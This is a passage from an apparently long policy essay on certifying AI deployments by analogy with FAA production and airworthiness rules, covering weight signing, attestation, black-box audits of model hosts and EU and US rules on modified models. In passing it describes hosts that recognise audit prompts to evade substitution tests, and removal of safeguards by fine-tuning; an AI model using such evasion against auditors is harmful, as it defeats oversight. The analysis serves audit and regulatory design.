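| (m) In-service feedback | The company passes on reports of failures and helps the design's owner fix them | Hosts send reports of failures to the model's developer | Survives |
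| (n) Quality escapes | The company deals with bad items it has already released | The company finds misconfigured servers and the answers they gave | Survives |
| (o) Release documents | Authorised staff sign papers for engines, propellers and parts, if the company issues them | A developer signs files for other hosts but needs no papers for its own servers | Mostly lapses |

The elements that shrink mostly concern making, checking and storing physical objects. Computers can do this work on every server with little effort. The other elements concern decisions and information, and perfect copying of the weights doesn't make those easier to manage.

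Supplier control could be harder for an AI company than for a factory. The company may rent its chips from a cloud provider and use inference software written by volunteers. If the provider discovers that some chips miscalculate, it has to tell the company which machines contained them and when. The FAA can inspect an aircraft manufacturer's suppliers under § 21.140, but the software volunteers have no contract with the AI company and may not agree to an inspection.

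The element on nonconforming items requires that scrapped parts be made unusable. This rule is relevant to software too. xAI's trouble with Grok in July 2025 came partly from outdated instructions that an update brought back into use. Deleting a withdrawn prompt, or blocking servers from loading it, is the equivalent of cutting up a rejected part.

Calibration also has a close counterpart, because companies often use one model to grade another's answers. In the jailbreak study, the automatic grader counted 52.8% of responses as failures to refuse, but Chang and colleagues corrected the figure to 27.8% after checking a sample of its labels. A grader with that much error could still help a company spot one server that differed from the rest, but it could not show whether the service met a limit in its licence.

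### Tracing a wrong setting

A quality escape is a defective item that has left the quality system. Under § 21.137(n), the company must have procedures for identifying such items, analysing them and starting corrective action. The rule also covers products that failed to meet the quality system's requirements, so a server that skipped its check would be an escape even if its settings later proved correct.

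Suppose a company's 2,000 servers share 10 million requests a day equally. A safety classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1, and the approved design blocks anything above 0.5. On Monday at 9 a.m., an update mistakenly raises the limit to 0.9 on 40 servers. An automatic comparison with the approved settings finds the error at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

The company should first stop sending requests to the 40 servers and save their settings and logs, because correcting the number right away might destroy evidence of the cause. It should then search the other 1,960 servers for the same error, including any that received the update and have since restarted.

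Next, the company has to find when the fault began. If its logs record every change of settings, it can date the fault to Monday at 9 a.m. If it only has a weekly check, it has to assume the fault began right after the last good result.

The 40 servers are 2% of the total, so over three days they handled about 600,000 requests. Most were harmless and would have received the same answer with the correct limit. The company needs to review only the requests that scored between 0.5 and 0.9. If one request in 2,000 falls in that range, there are about 300 conversations, which a few people can read in a day.

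This depends on which records the company kept. If it had saved the scores but not which server handled each request, it would have to examine all 30 million requests from those three days, and about 15,000 would fall in the range. If it had not saved the scores, it would have to run the classifier again on the stored conversations. If it had deleted the conversations for privacy, it could estimate how many dangerous answers had reached users but could not find them. A regulator would therefore have to decide how long companies should keep such data, and might accept scores and server numbers without the text of the conversations.

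Routing determines how many users the company has to consider. If each request went to a random server, a user who sent 50 requests over the three days had about a 64% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the system kept each user on the same server, only about 2% of users were affected, but those users could have received many unsafe answers.

The company can't recall an answer the way a manufacturer recalls a part, but it can suspend an account whose user seems to have sought a weapon, warn a customer whose program includes faulty code, or report a serious danger to the authorities. It also has to find out why the update reached 40 servers with the wrong limit and why nobody noticed for three days. Resetting the limit would correct the servers but wouldn't prevent the same mistake in the next update.

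### Would a regulator add anything?

A software engineer might object that competent companies already do all this. They store settings under version control, release updates to a few servers first, watch for errors, reverse bad changes and write reports after failures. Anthropic found, corrected and publicly explained its three server faults in 2025 without a production certificate.

The objection is right that a regulator would have little to teach the best companies about running servers. An agency should accept their existing tools and logs instead of requiring a parallel set of paperwork. But the FAA's rules also impose duties that a company can't drop when it is busy or short of money. The eCFR lists several:

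- The company must give the FAA its quality manual for approval (§ 21.138) and name a manager with authority over all production (§ 21.135).
- It must let the FAA inspect its facilities, data and products (§ 21.140).
- It must immediately notify the FAA of any change to the quality system that may affect conformity (§ 21.150).
- The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate (§ 21.143).

Under § 21.3, the holder of a type certificate must report certain dangerous defects within 24 hours of determining that they exist. The listed dangers include fires and engine failures, so an AI regulator would need its own list, perhaps including a safeguard that stopped working. The deadline would not have helped anyone detect Anthropic's faults sooner, because the 24 hours start only once the company has determined that a defect exists.

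Section 21.150 requires a company to report changes to its quality system, such as dropping a test before release, so a company that updates its software every day would not have to report each update. It would have to tell the agency if it wanted to replace its daily comparison of settings with a weekly one.

Boeing's missing bolts are the best evidence against expecting too much from this oversight. Boeing had a production certificate and was subject to all fifteen elements, but its problems with removing parts continued for at least ten years despite repeated FAA audits. An AI agency with few experienced inspectors could easily do worse.

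Even so, the differences between companies hosting the same model suggest that good practice is far from universal. A customer usually can't see whether a host has turned off a safeguard, and a malicious user may prefer a host that has. The case for a production certificate is therefore strongest where a missing safeguard could help someone cause serious harm. The expense would be hard to justify for a company whose model only answers questions about hotel bookings.

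A good production system also can't replace approval of the design. The FDA explored something close to that in its Software Precertification Pilot Program, which ran from 2017 to 2022 (*Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*). The idea was to clear medical software according to how much the agency trusted its manufacturer. The agency conceded that it lacked the legal authority to create the programme as first envisioned (RAPS, *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*). Aviation avoids the problem by requiring a manufacturer to hold or license an approved design before it can apply for a production certificate (§ 21.132).

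## What would a certificate for each deployment check?

An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft and depends on its identity (whether it is the approved design), its condition (whether it is still fit to fly) and its registration (who answers for it). Under the eCFR, only the registered owner or the owner's agent may apply for a certificate (§ 21.173), and the applicant normally has to show that the aircraft carries the prescribed identification (§ 21.182). The certificate stays in effect only while the aircraft is properly maintained and remains on the US register (§ 21.181).

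A certificate for a deployment would also need to check identity, condition and registration. Perfect copying makes identity much easier to check but helps little with the other two.

### Hashing and signing the weights

A large model usually comes as a folder containing the weights, split across several files, along with settings and the table that converts text into tokens. To sign the folder, software hashes every file and writes each hash beside the file's path in a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has. Anyone who downloads the folder can recompute the hashes, compare them with the manifest, and check the signature with the publisher's public key.

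If someone alters a single weight, that file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If they also change the manifest to match, its signature is no longer valid. Unlike the cyclic redundancy checks used on aircraft, these hashes also protect against deliberate tampering, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A specification followed in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead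 the project, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard too.

A valid signature shows that NVIDIA published the file and that nobody has tampered with it since, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. It doesn't show that the model is safe or that a host is running it. A host could verify one file and then load another. The system prompt, safeguards and inference software may also be outside the signed folder. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif adds that signing files doesn't cover the training data or the model's answers.

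The signature also stops applying when somebody quantizes the model. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the quantized file exactly from the full-precision one, partly because the format has no field for the software build used to quantize the model.

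The missing information can be small. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four collections. The details they had to supply included a compiler setting that controls whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds, and, for some models, a list of the precision used for each part. With these details, seven of the eight files came out bit-identical on one common type of processor. A regulator could require publishers to record such details, and a matching hash would then show that a quantized file came from the approved weights. The quantizer's signature can't show this, because a quantizer who has planted a fault in the file can still sign it validly.

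### Signed statements from the hardware

The model that is running may differ from the file on the disk. Attestation addresses this by having a chip sign a statement of what it has loaded or run.

Some voting machines already work this way. VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* describes a machine that combines a hash of its system software with the version number, the election and the current time. The machine's security chip signs the result, and the screen displays the signed result as a QR code. An official scans the code, and a website checks that the machine's certificate comes from VotingWorks and that the signature is valid. Including the time makes it harder to pass off an old code as new.

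An AI server could sign a similar statement covering its weights, inference software, settings and system prompt. The statement would identify much more of the configuration than a signed weights file, and the regulator could compare it with a list of approved combinations.

The statement would still describe only what the hardware measured, when it measured it. If the measurement happens at loading, it may miss a later change in memory. Someone who steals the chip's key can sign anything, and a chip with faulty arithmetic can correctly attest that it loaded the right file. A customer also needs a way to know that a request went to the attested server and not to an unattested one.

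### Voting machines and slot machines

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) already approves voting software once and then helps officials check copies in the field. An accredited laboratory reviews a voting system's source code, obtains any necessary commercial software from trusted sources and checks its hashes. It then produces the official version, called the trusted build. The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual* also requires the manufacturer to deposit the software in a repository and create tools for identifying the system before receiving a certificate.

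County officials can then compare their machines with the trusted build's hashes. The EAC's *Cochise County, Arizona Hash Verification Project* (2026) describes a voluntary two-day review in September 2025 to confirm that the county's installed system matched the certified one. The EAC (2026) also reported that every component reviewed in Benton County, Washington, matched, and that the county now checks hashes when it prepares for elections. A hash check doesn't repeat the laboratory's evaluation of the software's quality.

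The check is only as independent as the person doing it. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* quotes a state election office that complained to the manufacturer ES&S about technicians installing the software and then validating it themselves. The office said that one purpose of the check was "to keep the vendor honest". Local officials who do the check themselves may still depend on the manufacturer. Training slides from the Texas Secretary of State tell them that the vendor will supply the steps for generating the hashes. An AI host that reports its own hashes to a regulator would have the same conflict of interest.

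Nevada's rules for gambling machines place more responsibility on the operator. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 463.305* (2020), the state keeps a list of approved devices, and anyone who operates an unapproved model or a significant unapproved modification faces disciplinary action. Independent laboratories inspect and certify devices under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14, Manufacturers, Distributors, etc* (2026). The Board may also inspect any gaming device. An inspector who has the approved program's hash can check a machine on the casino floor for unapproved modifications without repeating the laboratory's tests.

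An AI regulator would probably need powers closer to Nevada's than to the EAC's voluntary reviews. Many hosts didn't develop the models they run, so rules that bind only developers wouldn't cover them. The hosts with the most to hide would also be the least likely to volunteer for review.

### Testing a model by its answers

A customer who can't inspect the server can still compare its answers with those of the approved weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The customer sends the same prompts several times each to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

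Suppose that a prompt has a one-word answer. The approved weights produce "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the host's model produces each half the time. Two answers from the approved weights match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the host match with probability 0.5, and so do one from each. The test adds the match rates within each source and subtracts twice the rate between them:

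0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18

If the two sources behaved identically, the result would be 0. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two answers agree.

A small sample rarely gives a difference of exactly 0, even when the models are the same. Gao and colleagues therefore drew both sets of answers from the approved weights 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a hidden text watermark, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

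The researchers then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses through which companies sell access to a model. Nine companies ran these endpoints in the summer of 2024, all serving versions of Meta's Llama. An endpoint failed only if it differed from the published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. The tests had a 1% false alarm rate, so chance would explain fewer than one of these failures. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, which passed every test. It also says that no company saw the results before publication.

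A failure doesn't show its cause, and some of the 11 hosts may have failed for harmless reasons. But one of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the Llama weights about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did.

### What later audits found

Later researchers have looked for changes over time, which a single audit can't find. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of the answer. These probabilities vary slightly because of rounding, so they looked for lasting shifts in the averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training.

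They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a change to the model from a change only to the company's chips or software. It also works only if the host reveals probabilities, as 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did.

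Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for probabilities by using near-ties. At temperature 0, if a prompt's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other. A very small change to the model can break the tie, so that only one appears. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

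The worst results come from resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without disclosing how they obtain access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three such services by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven failed. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

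The researchers also measured the tests' error rates on endpoints they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At these error rates, a regulator could use a failed test as grounds for an inspection, but shouldn't revoke a certificate on one result.

A pass can also mislead, because a fingerprint that identifies the right model doesn't show that the rest of the configuration works. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, although one differed noticeably from the official version. Yet their accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers couldn't determine why.

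Dishonest hosts can make substitution even harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes hosts that recognise test questions and answer those with the real model, or that mix real and substituted answers at random. An auditor can make test questions harder to recognise by making them look ordinary. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that works on natural questions and needs only one request per prompt.

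### Checking answers against the weights

An auditor who has the approved weights can check individual answers much more closely. Even servers that run the approved model round numbers differently, so their answers don't always match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far each token departs from what the approved model would have generated.

Many inference programs choose a token by giving each candidate a score, adding random noise and taking the highest total. A seed determines the noise. If the host and the auditor use the same seed, they should choose the same token unless two totals are so close that rounding changes which is higher. The auditor runs the host's finished text through the approved model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and compares the totals. If the auditor's top token has a total of 5.02 and the host's token has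 5.01, rounding is a good explanation, but if the host's token has 2.00, something else is probably wrong.

In these experiments, honest setups matched each other on more than 98% of tokens, but faulty setups often matched on more than 95%, so the auditor has to combine evidence from many tokens. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the hardest of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested. Each figure is the chance that a batch of text from a faulty setup looks more suspicious than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

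| Tokens checked | Weights at 4 bits | Cache at 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The method detects 4-bit quantization within a few hundred tokens, or about a page of text, but is less able to detect the small temperature error. The honest setups in this test included different types of chip, which made small faults harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. When the auditor used the same chips and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature error. A regulator that allows a wide range of hardware therefore has to accept weaker checks.

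In a second version of the method, the host sends a compressed record of the model's intermediate results. This version detects 4-bit weights after two tokens, but it doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A host could write the text some other way and then run it through the model to produce the record.

Zero-knowledge proofs can provide stronger evidence by showing mathematically that a computer carried out a particular calculation. For a model with 13 billion weights, Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove each step. At that speed, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days.

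The researchers also tried their method on five public hosts of a small Llama model. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. This kind of check can therefore expose a wrong prompt, which a hash of the weights would miss.

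This method can't easily expose a missing safeguard. If a host turns off the filter that blocks dangerous requests, its answers to harmless ones may still be exactly right, so the auditor would also have to send requests that the filter should block. The auditor also needs the weights. For models such as Claude or GPT, the developers could use the method, as could a regulator with access, but customers couldn't.

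### How long should a check last?

The weights will produce the same hash next year as they do today. By then, the operator may have moved the model to other chips or updated the inference software, and someone may have published a new way around the safeguards.

Aviation rules treat known weaknesses as part of an aircraft's condition. To get a standard certificate for a used aircraft, the applicant must show that it complies with any applicable airworthiness directives, and the aircraft must pass an inspection (§ 21.183(d)). A light-sport aircraft's certificate remains in effect only while the aircraft has no unsafe condition and isn't likely to develop one (§ 21.181). An unchanged aircraft can therefore stop qualifying when engineers learn something new about its design.

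The same rule would suit AI deployments. Suppose an operator still ran Fable 5 with its original classifier after Anthropic had released the one that blocked the Amazon jailbreak. Every hash would match the original approval, but the deployment would have a known weakness with an available fix. A regulator should be able to set a deadline for installing the new classifier and treat the certificate as invalid if the operator misses it.

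A standard airworthiness certificate needs no expiry date partly because mechanics keep inspecting the aircraft and recording their work. The FAA does set a limit for some experimental aircraft, such as three years for those used in research and development. Three years would be far too long between checks of an AI deployment. In the hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints, suspected changes occurred at a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If they came at random, the chance of at least one in three years would be 1 − e^(−0.86 × 3), or about 92%. Over a month it would be about 7%. The later study of 53 endpoints found changes almost three times as often, which would raise the monthly figure to about 18%. Many of these changes may not have affected safety, but a certificate based on an old test can't show which ones did.

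Frequent checks are cheap. The first monitoring method would cost about 14 cents a year to run hourly on one endpoint at the prices its developers assumed, and the second about 52 cents. A regulator could let a certificate lapse if a week passed without a successful identity check. It could test for faulty chips less often, and repeat the expensive safety evaluations only after a design change, a new attack or a much better scaffold.

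When an automatic check finds a change, someone has to explain it. The researchers who asked companies about suspected changes got no explanations, because the companies didn't have to give any. An aircraft's owner must let the FAA inspect it on request (§ 21.181(b)), and an AI operator would need a similar duty to open its logs and servers to inspection.

### Registering the operator

Registration gives the regulator someone to hold to these duties and to notify of a new weakness. At present, a regulator that discovered a dangerous fault in a reseller's service would often not know whom to contact. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 such services. Individuals who gave no transparent identity information ran 15 of them, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Four had closed by the time the paper was published.

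Giving every deployment its own number, as aviation does with aircraft, would achieve little, because large services start and stop deployments so often. The regulator could instead register each operator and the configurations it runs, and rely on the operator's logs for the individual machines.

The certificate should also stay with the operator. An airworthiness certificate passes to the buyer with the aircraft (§ 21.179), and the seller can no longer fly that aircraft. Someone who passes on a weights file normally keeps a copy, so both parties can then run the model. The new operator may have different chips, prompts and safeguards, so it should have to register and pass its own checks.

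These checks don't stop someone who has the weights and doesn't want a certificate. They can train the model further to weaken its refusals, delete the safeguards and run the result in private. The altered file will have a different hash, but nobody will notice unless they check it. The model is also easier to hide than an unregistered airliner, which needs a runway, because a model with 70 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits, fits on a memory stick.

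Regulators could still make unregistered models harder to use at scale, for example by requiring cloud companies to rent chips only to registered operators. That would catch careless hosts and many dishonest businesses, but not somebody with enough chips of their own. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the regulator's main chance to prevent misuse comes before they are released. Deployment certificates can cover every copy of private weights only as long as nobody steals the file.

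## Where do laws and proposals draw the line between a copy and a new model?

A regulator can check copies with a hash, but it is harder to decide which changes to an approved model need a new approval. Aviation regulators classify changes as minor or major by their effect on airworthiness. The EU, California and New York don't require government approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, but they attach duties to new or modified models, so they also need a way to tell when a model is new.

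To compare the rules, suppose a developer trains a language model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total, which is above every compute threshold discussed below. The developer tests the model at 16 bits with a system prompt for ordinary chat. Somebody then quantizes it to 4 bits, writes a new system prompt, and adds a scaffold that lets it browse the web and run programs. Nobody trains it further, and the hash of the original weights file stays the same.

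These changes could matter a great deal because quantization can restore knowledge that developers thought they had removed, and a better scaffold can make a model far more capable.

### A licence for the model itself

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how an American licence based on the FAA's type certification might work. An imagined agency, the Federal AI Administration, would oversee any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would need permission to start training. During training, the agency and the developer would agree on safety requirements and the tests for each one. If the model passed, the agency would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of use, and any other deployment would be illegal.

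Approval applies to "precisely the model itself", not to the systems people build with it. But it also covers some of the configuration, because the deployment card can require particular safeguards, monitoring and security. If a model fails a requirement, its developer may also ask to change the planned deployment instead of the model. The same weights could therefore qualify for use by a company's own staff but not for public release.

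Something like a production certificate remains, since the agency would certify the data centres that train and run the model. This certificate would mainly cover protection against theft, with each centre's security level based on how capable an attacker it could keep out. It wouldn't show whether the centre's servers have the right settings. The agency's inspectors would check those separately against the deployment card.

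The scheme has no certificate for each deployment. Salvador does worry that a developer could get one model approved and then run another, which such a certificate would address. The report's example of cheating is Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An employee eventually told regulators, against supervisors' instructions. Salvador suggests protecting whistleblowers, checking hardware and giving models identification numbers, but still counts swapping models after approval among the scheme's hardest problems.

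A developer that fine-tunes its model during the approval process has to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already done. After approval, a developer that wants to fine-tune the model against a newly discovered threat notifies the agency and can normally keep the model running. The agency may then ask for a sample of tests, depending on how significant the change is.

The more lenient rule makes sense because delaying a repair leaves the public exposed to the original fault. But repairs cause faults too, as the FDA's recall figures showed. I would let an urgent fix go out at once and require the full sample of tests soon afterwards.

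Salvador gives no rule for quantization. A strict agency could treat the 4-bit version in the test case as a different model from the one it examined, but the developer could reply that it had not fine-tuned the model. The agency and developer would consider the new scaffold later, if at all, when their periodic retests with the best available tools might show that the model had become more capable.

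### Anthropic's comparison with airplanes

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US should model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

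The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay resembles aircraft certification less than the comparison suggests. Developers would test their own models, publish the results and regularly hire an independent evaluator, but they wouldn't need approval before each release. In the version with the strongest enforcement, an agency could fine a developer or prohibit further releases, but only for listed violations. One of these is a finding that the developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards active. Anthropic presents this version as one option and says governments could start with something lighter.

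The framework is a way to assess configurations, but nobody receives a certificate. A developer would have to publish a new system card when it releases a model for general access that is "materially more capable" than its earlier ones in any of the four risk areas. It would also need one when it releases a model under "materially weaker safeguards" than a comparable earlier model had. The rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

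These triggers improve on Anthropic's earlier proposal for federal legislation, which would have had developers update a system card when a model was "substantially modified". That wording leaves room for argument about how much of the model changed. The newer triggers depend on the change's effect, as aviation's rules do, so they cover a weakened filter even if the weights are the same.

They also have gaps. The duty applies to general access, so a company could release a version with weaker safeguards to selected customers without a new system card. Anthropic offers Mythos in roughly this way. The six-monthly risk reports would still cover such a version, but possibly months later. The developer is also the first to judge what is "material", and it publishes the card at release, so outsiders have no chance to object beforehand.

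The framework includes parts of a production certificate. Each developer would certify once a year that it had complied with its own safety framework, and would maintain a security programme covering the systems that run its models. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Malicious changes to the weights count as such an incident, but an accidental failure of a safeguard counts only if serious harm follows. Anthropic's three server faults in 2025 would probably not have qualified. An aircraft factory, by contrast, has to deal with a nonconforming part even if nobody has been hurt.

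By November 2026, Amodei had shifted some attention from individual models to the companies that build them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier as a whole. None of these principles defines when a modified model becomes a new one.

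Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Of the roles in these proposals, theirs would be the closest to that of an FAA inspector on the factory floor. They might notice that the company had begun serving a 4-bit version of a model, which someone reading the system card six months later could easily miss. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

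### Who benefits from a strict rule?

Critics suspect that companies like Anthropic want regulation to keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, gains control over the agency meant to regulate it.

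The thresholds in Anthropic's framework are a partial answer. A start-up that spends $20 million a year on AI would have no duties under the framework, so the direct costs would fall on Anthropic and a few rivals of similar size. Salvador similarly argues that small companies can't afford to train models above 10²⁶ operations, and that subsidies could help any that try.

I find this convincing for training but less so for modification. Small companies rarely train frontier models, but thousands of them adapt one. If every quantized version and every new scaffold needed approval, a large developer could assign the paperwork to a department, but a five-person company might give up. Established developers therefore have a commercial reason, and perhaps also a safety reason, to favour a broad definition of a new model.

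Large companies can also use their influence to weaken the rules. Salvador says Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from one certification requirement. Companies' fees supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024, and Salvador suggests similar fees for AI but warns about regulatory capture. Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. That seems sensible, but somebody still has to decide what earns a good rating, and the companies with the most expertise will want to influence that decision.

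A different objection is that nobody yet knows what the tests should be. Salvador rates five of twelve difficulties with the licensing plan as "deep", meaning that the plan needs significant further work before it could succeed. The five include writing a complete list of safety requirements and showing that a model meets them. A precise rule about when to repeat the tests adds little if the original tests are unreliable.

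### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is roughly the weights, while a system is a product that includes a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the main pretraining run, and anything the provider does to the model afterwards "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". The guidelines name quantization as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the original developer makes all the changes in the test case, the result is still legally the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, reads the guidelines the same way and adds that the developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model.

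This is less alarming than it would be under a system of one-time approvals, where a developer could get a model approved and then change it completely. The EU instead requires the provider of a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, to assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle. The European Commission expects more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. A developer about to release a 4-bit version with new tools should therefore reconsider the risks, even though the release does not count as a new model. The drawback is that the developer decides how much testing the change needs.

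According to the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Under the guidelines, a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute indicates such a change.

For the model in the test case, a third of the original training compute is 4 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of a standard threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵, and a third of it is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a twelfth of the test case's true figure of 4 × 10²⁵. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make customers who modify its model liable at a lower level of compute.

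The European Commission also treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who changed a model. This matters because some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights.

A company that crosses the line must document its modification and the data it used, but not the rest of the model. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce that risk. Very few companies are in this position, and the Commission describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

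The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the European Commission intends to enforce it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

### Changes that need no training

The one-third test is sensible because teaching a model something new usually takes data, and the compute required grows with both the amount of data and the size of the model. A company can also do the calculation before it starts work, without paying for safety tests or waiting for a regulator's opinion. Because the test measures the modification relative to the original, it treats small and large models alike.

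But the changes in the test case need almost no compute. A typical way to quantize a model is to run 128 passages of 2,048 tokens through it as calibration data. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so this comes to about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or less than one hundred-millionth of the one-third threshold. Simple rounding needs no calibration data. Writing a system prompt or a scaffold takes no training compute, so the company would get no closer to the threshold however many it wrote.

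Compute is a poor guide even for some changes that do involve training. Fine-tuning this model on 10 million tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Salvador cites experiments in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. Training a model to stop refusing chemistry questions may take very little data, even though teaching it chemistry takes a lot.

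The test can also err by treating a modified model as new when it is no more dangerous than the original. For example, a company might improve a model's Finnish and Estonian using half as much compute as the original training took, and so become the provider of a new model.

The guidelines treat compute only as an indicator of whether a model has changed significantly. A regulator could therefore argue that a company that removed the model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk, regardless of how much compute it used. The European Commission's shorter public explanation gives such a company little warning. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third compute threshold, though it also mentions case-by-case assessment.

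### The EU's rule for systems

The AI Act's rule for systems is much closer to aviation's. It applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Under Article 3(23), a "substantial modification" is a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment. A provider can avoid reassessment for some changes by describing them in advance, as with the FDA's change control plans.

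This rule could easily apply to the test case if the model were part of a high-risk system. A company that gave a customer-service model a prompt and tools for ranking job applicants would have changed the model's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of how many operations the change took.

However, the high-risk category depends on what a system is for. An agent for general programming is usually outside it, even if it could help someone attack a hospital's computers. The rule that takes prompts and scaffolds into account therefore doesn't cover the agents that licensing proposals are concerned with, while the rule that covers those agents' models applies regardless of prompts and scaffolds. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring.

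### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

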